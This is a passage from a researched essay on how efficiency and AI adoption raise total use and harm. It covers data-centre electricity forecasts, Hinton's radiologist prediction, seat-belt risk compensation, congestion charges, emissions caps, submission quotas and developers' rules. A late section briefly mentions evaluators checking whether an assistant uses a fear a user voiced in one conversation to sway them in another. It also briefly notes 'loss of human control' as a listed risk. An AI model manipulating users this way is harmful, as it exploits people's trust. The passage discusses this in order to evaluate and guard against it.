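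Google's total energy use was rising, so a constant share of it was rising too. The factor of 83 applies to a model of fixed quality, but developers used much of the improvement to train larger models. Patterson and colleagues thought that budgets would help to limit energy use, since "everything has a budget". But the largest technology companies then raised their budgets, investing more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA.

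The early evidence was mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in training emissions within each kind of task. For machine translation, emissions had peaked in 2019. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that the impacts of training were still growing despite efforts to reduce carbon, and that replacing chips more often shifts some of the damage from running them to making them. The plateau has not arrived as soon as one might have hoped. The forecast is still hard to refute, because it applies only if everyone adopts the four practices and it extends to the end of the decade.

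The way people use AI also changed. The IEA calculates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. So someone who expected AI to be a better search engine would have had good reason not to worry about electricity. Video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request, and a forecaster in 2021 would have had to guess that people would want them.

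### Forecasts for 2030

American data centres used more than 200 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 4.8% of the country's electricity, according to *AI for AI* (2026). In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, with a range from 521 to 843. In 2025 the IEA, using a broadly similar method, projected about 430 for 2030. The 649 figure rises to 782 if the AI servers that answer users both run harder and draw more power when idle than Smith and colleagues assumed.

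Forecasts for the next year or so are much better. Worldwide growth of 17% in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projection. Smith and colleagues explain that longer forecasts are less reliable because customers order chips between six months and two years ahead, and beyond that analysts are estimating what people will want to buy. Analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because manufacturers are selling fewer, more powerful chips.

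It is also hard to predict where the growth will occur. Developers often request connections from several utilities but build in only one place. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) warns that planners overstate demand if they add up all these requests. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its conditions in 2025, the requests in its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Koomey compared four large utility areas in Ohio and found significant growth only in AEP's. He adds in *MIT processor database just released* (2026) that demand in many states isn't growing.

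Utilities can't wait for better information because a large gas plant takes about four years to build and a typical transmission line more than ten, much longer than a data centre. The Bulletin describes an earlier case in the Pacific Northwest, where electricity demand had grown by 7% a year for two decades and planners expected that growth to continue. The Washington Public Power Supply System started five nuclear plants and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, and some customers are still paying for reactors that never produced power.

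In *New report out today*, Koomey (2026) advises regulators to resist a well-documented tendency to overestimate the energy use of information technology. This is good advice for judging any single alarming number, and it would have served regulators well from 1999 to 2016. After 2017, it would have been a worse mistake to assume that such estimates are always too high.

### Hinton and the radiologists

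Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that medical schools and hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read medical scans better than radiologists could.

Demand for radiologists rose instead. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. According to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress* that September, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. After inflation, the increase was about 9%. Vacancy rates were also at record highs. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that the health service had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed in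 2024.

Hinton told the *Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is reasonable for image analysis, since AI support in a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and doctors found more cancers. But the advice to stop training radiologists also depends on a forecast about jobs, and the direction of that forecast was wrong, at least up to 2025.

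Two facts that researchers had published before 2016 should have made anyone cautious about that second forecast. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012, in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could handle

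1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

times as many scans. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%.

Second, the number of scans had grown by more than that before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which allowed radiologists to work faster. At one hospital in Vancouver, their productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American increased by 60%. Digital images caused only part of this increase, because scanners had also become faster and better. Still, a forecaster in 2016 had no good reason to assume that the number of scans would stay the same.

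Acting on the forecast would have left the United States short of radiologists. A radiologist there trains for about five years after medical school. If every programme had stopped admitting doctors in 2016, five classes would have been missing by 2025. At roughly 1,100 doctors each, those classes make up about 15% of the country's radiologists. Replacements would have taken another five years to train. Training too many radiologists would have been a smaller mistake, because surplus doctors can do other work.

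Hinton could still prove right about jobs. AI systems have improved a great deal since the period these figures cover, and the calculation with 36% would no longer apply if software could also write the report, answer the surgeon's questions and take legal responsibility.

### Predictions from 2021 and 2022

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a year before ChatGPT. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (2022), Lynn Kaack and colleagues distinguished between the emissions from computing, the immediate effects of using AI for particular tasks, and wider changes in how people live and what they buy. Luccioni and colleagues cite this paper as a warning about rebound.

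Neither paper attached probabilities, sizes or dates to most of its predictions, so one can grade little besides direction and form.

| Prediction | Source | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False information in law or medicine harms people | Weidinger | True |
| Large models have substantial environmental costs | Both | True for electricity |
| AI helps companies extract more oil and gas | Kaack | True in some cases, total unknown |
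| Synthetic text floods public consultations | Weidinger | Flooding occurred, but mostly in another form |
| Benefits go mainly to people with better access and skills | Weidinger | Mostly false for writing |
| Disinformation becomes cheaper and more effective | Weidinger | Cheaper, but its effectiveness is disputed |
| AI displaces workers and increases inequality | Weidinger | Too early to judge |
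| Self-driving cars lead people to travel more | Kaack | Too few cars to judge |
| Efficiency gains from AI raise consumption elsewhere | Kaack | Nobody has measured it |

The first prediction was the most precise. Courts now regularly find invented citations in legal filings, which is almost exactly the harm that Weidinger and colleagues described. Language models were already making things up in 2021, so the researchers only had to assume that people would trust the models.

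They also foresaw floods of text, but expected manipulators to send them. Their precedent was an American consultation in 2017, in which bots submitted huge numbers of comments to create a false impression of public opinion. Most of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues later documented came from ordinary people with genuine requests. An agency that had prepared for the forecast would have bought software to detect bots, which would not have helped it handle long letters from real citizens.

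The prediction about unequal benefits was the least accurate, at least for writing. Weidinger and colleagues expected people with poor internet access or few skills to miss out. Many did, but among those who used AI, researchers writing in a second language increased their output most, and weaker writers improved their job applications most. The prediction might be more accurate for agents, which cost more to run and take more skill to direct.

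Luccioni and colleagues describe an agreement between Microsoft and ExxonMobil that was meant to add 50,000 barrels a day to the oil company's output in Texas and New Mexico. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the agreement could add far more carbon than Microsoft planned to remove that year. The estimate covers only one agreement, and some of the oil would have replaced oil from elsewhere.

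Researchers can sometimes measure how people will respond to a technology before it arrives. In a 2018 experiment, Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week to simulate having a self-driving car. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because people sent them on errands without riding in them. This is better evidence than an opinion, although the sample was tiny, the trial was short, and the novelty may have encouraged extra travel.

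None of the 21 headings in Weidinger and colleagues' list is about institutions that receive too many honest submissions, experts who lose their skills, or public forums where people stop asking questions. Those effects come from people using AI that works well, while most of the list concerns AI that makes mistakes or is used for bad purposes.

### What made an effect predictable

These cases suggest that different kinds of prior knowledge help with different parts of a forecast. A measured elasticity gives the size of the effect, as long as conditions have not changed much since the measurement. A fixed bottleneck shows where a queue will form, and a known substitute shows what people will use less of. Timing is usually the hardest part to forecast, and the best guide to it is what people have already ordered or begun to build.

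| Case | What forecasters could know in advance | What they could predict from it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic on new roads | Elasticities from similar cities | Direction and rough size |
| LED lighting | An elasticity from times when light was scarce | Direction for light, but not for electricity |
| Data-centre electricity | Chip orders for the next year or two | Size and timing over that period |
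| Radiologists | Time spent on images, and the effect of digital scans | That employment need not fall |
| Papers and bug reports | A limited number of expert reviewers | Direction and form |
| Stack Overflow | A substitute that answers in seconds | Direction |

The rule works better in some cases than in others. Applying it would have cast doubt on the LED forecast, at least for rich countries. But when two websites faced the same substitute, Stack Overflow lost nearly all its new questions, while Wikipedia kept most of its readers. One could have guessed that Stack Overflow would lose more, because its users had to wait for answers, but hardly that the difference would be so large.

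Identifying a bottleneck also does little to help predict when it will be overloaded. STOC already had a limited number of reviewers, and researchers could already use AI to write, but submissions did not surge until the 2027 edition. The surge probably came then because models had become good enough at proving theorems. To predict the year, a forecaster would have needed to predict that capability, and most mathematicians did not foresee it.

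Nobody had measured an elasticity for skill loss in advance, and the location of the bottleneck is not obvious. Research on pilots gave some reason to expect that mental skills would fade first. A hospital could not have used that research to predict whether its doctors would get worse at finding polyps, and the Polish and Norwegian studies still have conflicting results on that question.

This rule was drawn from the same cases it explains, so a fairer test would be a case nobody has counted yet, such as court filings. Courts have a limited number of judges, and AI has made writing a legal argument far easier for people without lawyers than for those who already had one. The rule therefore predicts that filings by people without lawyers will grow faster than other filings in the same courts, and that waiting times will grow most where judges were already behind. It does not predict how fast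 either will grow. If researchers compared court records from before and after 2023 and found no such differences, there would be good reason to doubt that bottlenecks make overload predictable.

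## Measures that act on total harm

Courts, universities and power companies can prepare for heavier use of AI without knowing exactly how much it will grow. Developers can make each use safer, and institutions and governments can limit the number of uses.

### Does safer technology lead to riskier use?

American rules dating from 1966 required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, but in 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found no overall fall in deaths. He argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, so they crashed more often and more pedestrians died, even though the drivers were more likely to survive each crash.

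Later studies mostly disagree about the size of this effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the devices was far larger. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, looked at people outside the car, such as pedestrians and cyclists. Seat belts cannot protect them, so if belts make drivers careless, more of them should die where more drivers wear belts.

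People are more likely to wear seat belts when driving is dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths would be misleading. Cohen and Einav therefore isolated the effect of belt use by using the seat-belt laws that American states passed at different times between 1983 and 1997. Wearing belts reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among everyone else.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. Under the rebound formula, that gap would count as a rebound of 46 to 73%. But they found no clear sign of riskier driving, so the government's figure was probably too high, much like the engineers' predictions for insulation in Michigan.

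Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. Most of their estimates show no increase in deaths among people outside the car, but a few do, so some risk compensation remains possible. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, a Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the effect in particular cases.

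Seat belts may be an unusually favourable case. A belt prevents 40 to 50% of front-seat deaths in a given accident, so drivers would need to have 1.7 to 2 times as many accidents to cancel the benefit. Few would accept that, since a crash still hurts and costs money. But someone who trusts an AI system more can easily give it ten times as many tasks, and its mistakes often harm somebody else. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies the seat-belt argument to AI and adds that fewer errors don't always mean less harm, because a more accurate classifier can make automated surveillance more effective.

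### Safety gains in a race

Competition could make risk compensation much worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state can wait and learn more, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

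The table applies the model's rules to one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, in which one of two states starts ahead and the two are not very hostile to each other. Where the model allows several outcomes, the table shows the safest.

| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Risk that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, then deploy a weaker version if the one behind catches up | 4% |
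| 19% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the other waits, but both deploy their most powerful version if they draw level | 10% |
| 15% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 16% |
| 10% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 11% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately | 6% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 15% makes a disaster four times as likely, because states that had held back now use it. Further safety work reduces the danger, but even when the risk is down to 6%, the race is more dangerous than it was at 25%.

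In this model of two rival states, safety research can raise total risk only while the technology is dangerous enough to deter the states from using it. Once they deploy their most powerful versions anyway, making those versions safer reduces total risk. Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are very hostile, because they would have deployed the technology regardless. The model assumes that both states know the risks exactly, which real governments do not.

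*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support to the idea that competition makes people take risks. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had done before. The experiment did not test whether safer technology leads to more disasters. On present evidence, developers should keep making AI safer but be careful with improvements that would lead people to use something they now consider too dangerous.

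### Congestion charges

A congestion charge makes drivers pay for the delay they cause. On the crowded road in the earlier example, where a journey takes 30 minutes, one more driver adds about an hour in total to everybody else's journeys. A fairly small fall in traffic can therefore save a lot of time. If 11% of drivers stay away because of the charge, the journey takes 24.4 minutes, which is 19% less.

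In 2003 London introduced a £5 daily charge for driving in the city centre. About 18% fewer cars, vans and lorries entered the zone, and delays fell by roughly 30%. In 2008 the charge was still keeping traffic well below its old level, but delays had returned. The city's transport authority blamed roadworks and its own decision to give more space to buses and pedestrians, which left less road for the remaining vehicles.

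Stockholm provides better evidence of cause and effect because it switched its congestion charge on, off and on again. Traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth during a seven-month trial in 2006, rose most of the way back when the trial ended, fell again after the charge became permanent in 2007, and stayed lower in later years. The charge also deterred drivers who had previously stayed away because of congestion, so they did not simply fill the freed space as they tend to after a city widens a road.

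New York has charged drivers to enter Manhattan below 60th Street since 5 January 2025. Drivers pay $9 a day for a car at peak hours and up to $21.60 for a large truck, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. In the first year, about 73,000 fewer vehicles entered the zone each day, a drop of 11%, according to *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the MTA, the transit agency that receives the money. The charge raised more than $550 million after costs.

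*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with similar cities, and estimates that the congestion charge made traffic in the zone 11% faster. The MTA's comparison with 2024 gives only 4% on weekdays, but a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed. Speeds also rose outside the zone, since drivers heading for Manhattan use other roads to get there. Far more trips stay outside the zone than enter it, so most of the benefit to drivers went to people who did not pay the charge.

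The effect on air quality is disputed. The MTA cites a Cornell study which found that fine-particle pollution in the zone fell by 22%. Cook and colleagues found little effect, and *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (Spangler, 2026) reports that a city study found almost no statistically significant change. The 22% figure is hard to believe, because the distance driven in the zone fell by only 7% and much of the city's fine-particle pollution comes from other sources.

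A flat charge is hardest on drivers with little money and no good alternative. The Public Policy Institute (2025) at Nova School of Business and Economics summarises an early version of Cook and colleagues' study, which found no significant harm to poorer neighbourhoods, where speeds may even have risen most. But data on speeds can't show who gave up a trip because of the $9 charge. The Trump administration also tried to end the charge, but a federal judge rejected the attempt in November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026).

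An AI equivalent of a road congestion charge should apply where the crowding occurs. For example, a fee for each submission to an overloaded office would affect only the use that adds to the queue. A tax on every token would also make it more expensive to translate a manual that no office has to read, much as a fuel tax makes it more expensive to drive on an empty road.

### Caps on emissions

A cap sets the quantity and leaves the price uncertain, while a charge does the opposite. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, power stations and heavy industry need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The authorities issue a limited number of permits, and companies can trade them.

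This removes rebound. Suppose, for example, that a region emits 100 tonnes, 20 of them from the electricity its data centres use, and that electricity is the data centres' only cost. The data centres then become twice as efficient.

| | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions without a cap | 92 | 106 |
| Total emissions with a binding cap of 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under a cap on emissions, if data centres use more electricity, the price of permits rises until somebody else emits less. The regulator therefore does not need to know the elasticity of demand, which is especially useful for AI because nobody has measured it well.

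However, the cap cancels the saving from efficiency. In the first column, data centres need fewer permits, so other companies buy the spare ones and emit the difference. Efficiency then lowers the price of permits instead of total emissions, although cheap permits may make it easier for governments to agree on a lower cap later. The European system partly avoids losing the saving by withdrawing some surplus permits from the market and cancelling some of those.

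A cap prevents rebound only in what it covers. The European cap applies to the power stations that supply Europe's data centres, but not to water use, mining, or the factories in Asia that make the chips. Most American data centres use electricity from states without such a cap. Companies can also move. Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and developers built many just across the border in Malaysia.

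Within the covered area, higher prices most affect those least able to pay, who are unlikely to be AI companies. A household or an aluminium smelter may cut its electricity use before a data centre does. Governments can use the money from selling permits to protect households, but they then have to choose whom to protect.

Officials also need to know how much AI companies consume. Diab (2025), in *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative*, wants laws requiring AI companies to disclose the effects of their supply chains, energy use and discarded equipment, because voluntary reports leave out much of this information. Diab assumes that greater efficiency will make consumption increase sharply. The evidence does not establish this, but the case for disclosure doesn't depend on it, since better data would help to test the assumption. The EU's AI Act already requires developers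 to document the energy consumption of general-purpose models, but figures for individual models do not show the total energy consumed by everyone who uses them.

### Quotas and fees for submissions

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the world's medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each scientist who leads a project. Some researchers had submitted very large numbers of applications, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round, and the NIH suspected that AI had made this possible. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, but that rule is much harder to enforce than the limit of six.

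Scientists cannot pay to submit a seventh application, so the quota does not favour rich laboratories. It mainly restricts scientists who run large groups or take part in many joint projects, and it could hurt junior staff whose salaries depend on those applications. Applicants cannot easily use AI to invent a principal investigator, because universities apply on behalf of their staff, but a laboratory can still submit the extra proposals under other members' names.

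The NIH's quota limits how many applications each person can send, not the total. If 10,000 researchers each go from sending one application a year to sending three, the NIH receives 20,000 more a year without anyone exceeding the quota. STOC's limit of five papers per author likewise did not stop submissions from doubling.

A quota controls the total better when it is close to what people did before AI. In the example of 1,000 people writing to an office that can answer 100 letters, a limit of one letter each would restore everyone's 10% chance of an answer and save the office from sorting 9,000 extra letters. But the office would have to check that each sender is a different person, and some people need to write more than once, such as someone who has wrongly lost three benefits and needs to appeal each decision.

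An office can charge a fee without knowing who is writing, and AI does not reduce the fee. The AI conference IJCAI introduced a fee of $100 per paper for 2026, waived if none of the paper's authors has another submission, and said it would spend the money on reviewing. The effort of preparing submissions used to limit how many people sent, but it didn't help reviewers, whereas a fee can pay for some of their time.

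A fee can shut out people with legitimate claims, as it did in British employment tribunals. From 2013 workers had to pay up to £1,200 to bring a claim against an employer, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. The share of claims that succeeded did not rise, so the fees had discouraged people with good claims at least as much as people with bad ones. The Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017, largely because many people could not reasonably afford them. A company running hundreds of AI agents might hardly notice a fee of that size.

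A refundable deposit is fairer to people with good submissions, provided they can afford it up front. Suppose a software project takes $50 with each bug report and returns it if the bug is real. Someone who is right 90% of the time loses an average of $5 per report, while someone who is right 2% of the time loses $49. A deposit would have helped curl when many of its reports were invented, but it would help much less now that most are accurate, because curl would return nearly every deposit and still have to do the work. To deal with that load, curl would need to charge a fee it keeps or find more people to handle the reports.

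### What developers' rules say about scale

Some of the rules that AI companies have written for their models' behavior take into account how many people use them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that is best across all of them. It also says that copies of the same model make similar choices, so consistent mistakes add up, and that an assistant talking to so many people could influence a society's opinions far more than one person could.

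The constitution also addresses reliance. Claude may write code for someone who just wants the code, but it should take into account when someone has said they want to improve their own skills. This could reduce deskilling among people who know what they want to learn, but it does less to prevent it in a profession whose members each have a good reason to let AI do the work.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sorts the risks of an assistant's behaviour into misaligned goals, errors in carrying out a task, and harmful instructions. The harm caused by thousands of honest letters to one office fits none of these categories. OpenAI does address wider effects elsewhere in the document, where it commits not to let its models be used for manipulation at scale or for eroding participation in civic processes, and instructs the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

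European law defines the systemic risk of a general-purpose model partly by the model's reach and by whether harm can spread at scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
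- harmful manipulation.

These four risks all involve misuse or a misbehaving model. The code also tells developers of the most capable models to look for other risks, including risks to public mental health, the environment and democratic processes. A developer could therefore study overloaded institutions or lost skills under the code, but the list of four doesn't require it.

### Evaluating effects that build up

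Li and colleagues want developers to test whole histories of use rather than single answers, varying how often a user repeats a concern, the order in which they reveal personal details, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. An evaluator might check whether an assistant's answers about a quarrel become more certain when only one side has described it, or whether the assistant uses a fear that someone mentioned in one conversation to influence them in another. Tests with simulated users can reveal such behaviour, but only studies of real people can show whether it harms them.

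One objection is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should depend on the product, so that a tool for one isolated task needs much less than a personal adviser people use every day. Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting a harmful pattern may require a company to keep and analyse intimate conversations. Li and colleagues propose collecting little data, with consent, and deleting it after a limited time. That would protect users but make slow changes harder to find.

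Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors should follow how the parts of an AI product affect one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves their recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and a third produces a crisis response. A passing remark becomes a formal report to the employer, although a test of the language model alone might find nothing wrong. A cascade audit would trace what each component changed and which organisation controlled that component.

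Both proposals would find harms that tests of single answers miss. But a trajectory study follows a person and a cascade audit follows a product, so neither would count how many letters reach a benefits office or how many programmers can still work without AI.

### Who can see and control the total?

Developers can reasonably object that they see only part of the total. Neumann and Singh note that usually no organisation can see all the components of even one AI product, and competing products are even harder to observe. A company knows how many appeals its own assistant wrote last month, but not how many its competitors' assistants wrote or the length of the tribunal's queue.

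One company also can't do much alone. Suppose five assistants each write 2,000 of the 10,000 letters to the overloaded office, and one developer stops its assistant from writing them. If other assistants then write 80% of those letters, the total falls by only 400, or 4%. If the developer instead limited its users to one letter each, they would be at a serious disadvantage while everyone else sent ten. If its assistant were the only one, the same limit would leave its users slightly better off.

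Competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so a regulator or the office itself, rather than the developers, would have to set a common limit.

The objection is a much weaker argument against measurement. A developer can count its own users' appeals, grant applications and bug reports without showing anyone the text, and a regulator could add up the counts from several companies. The total would leave out submissions written with open models that people run on their own computers. The receiving office can fill that gap because it gets every submission, whichever model wrote it, and its records would show how fast the queue is growing.
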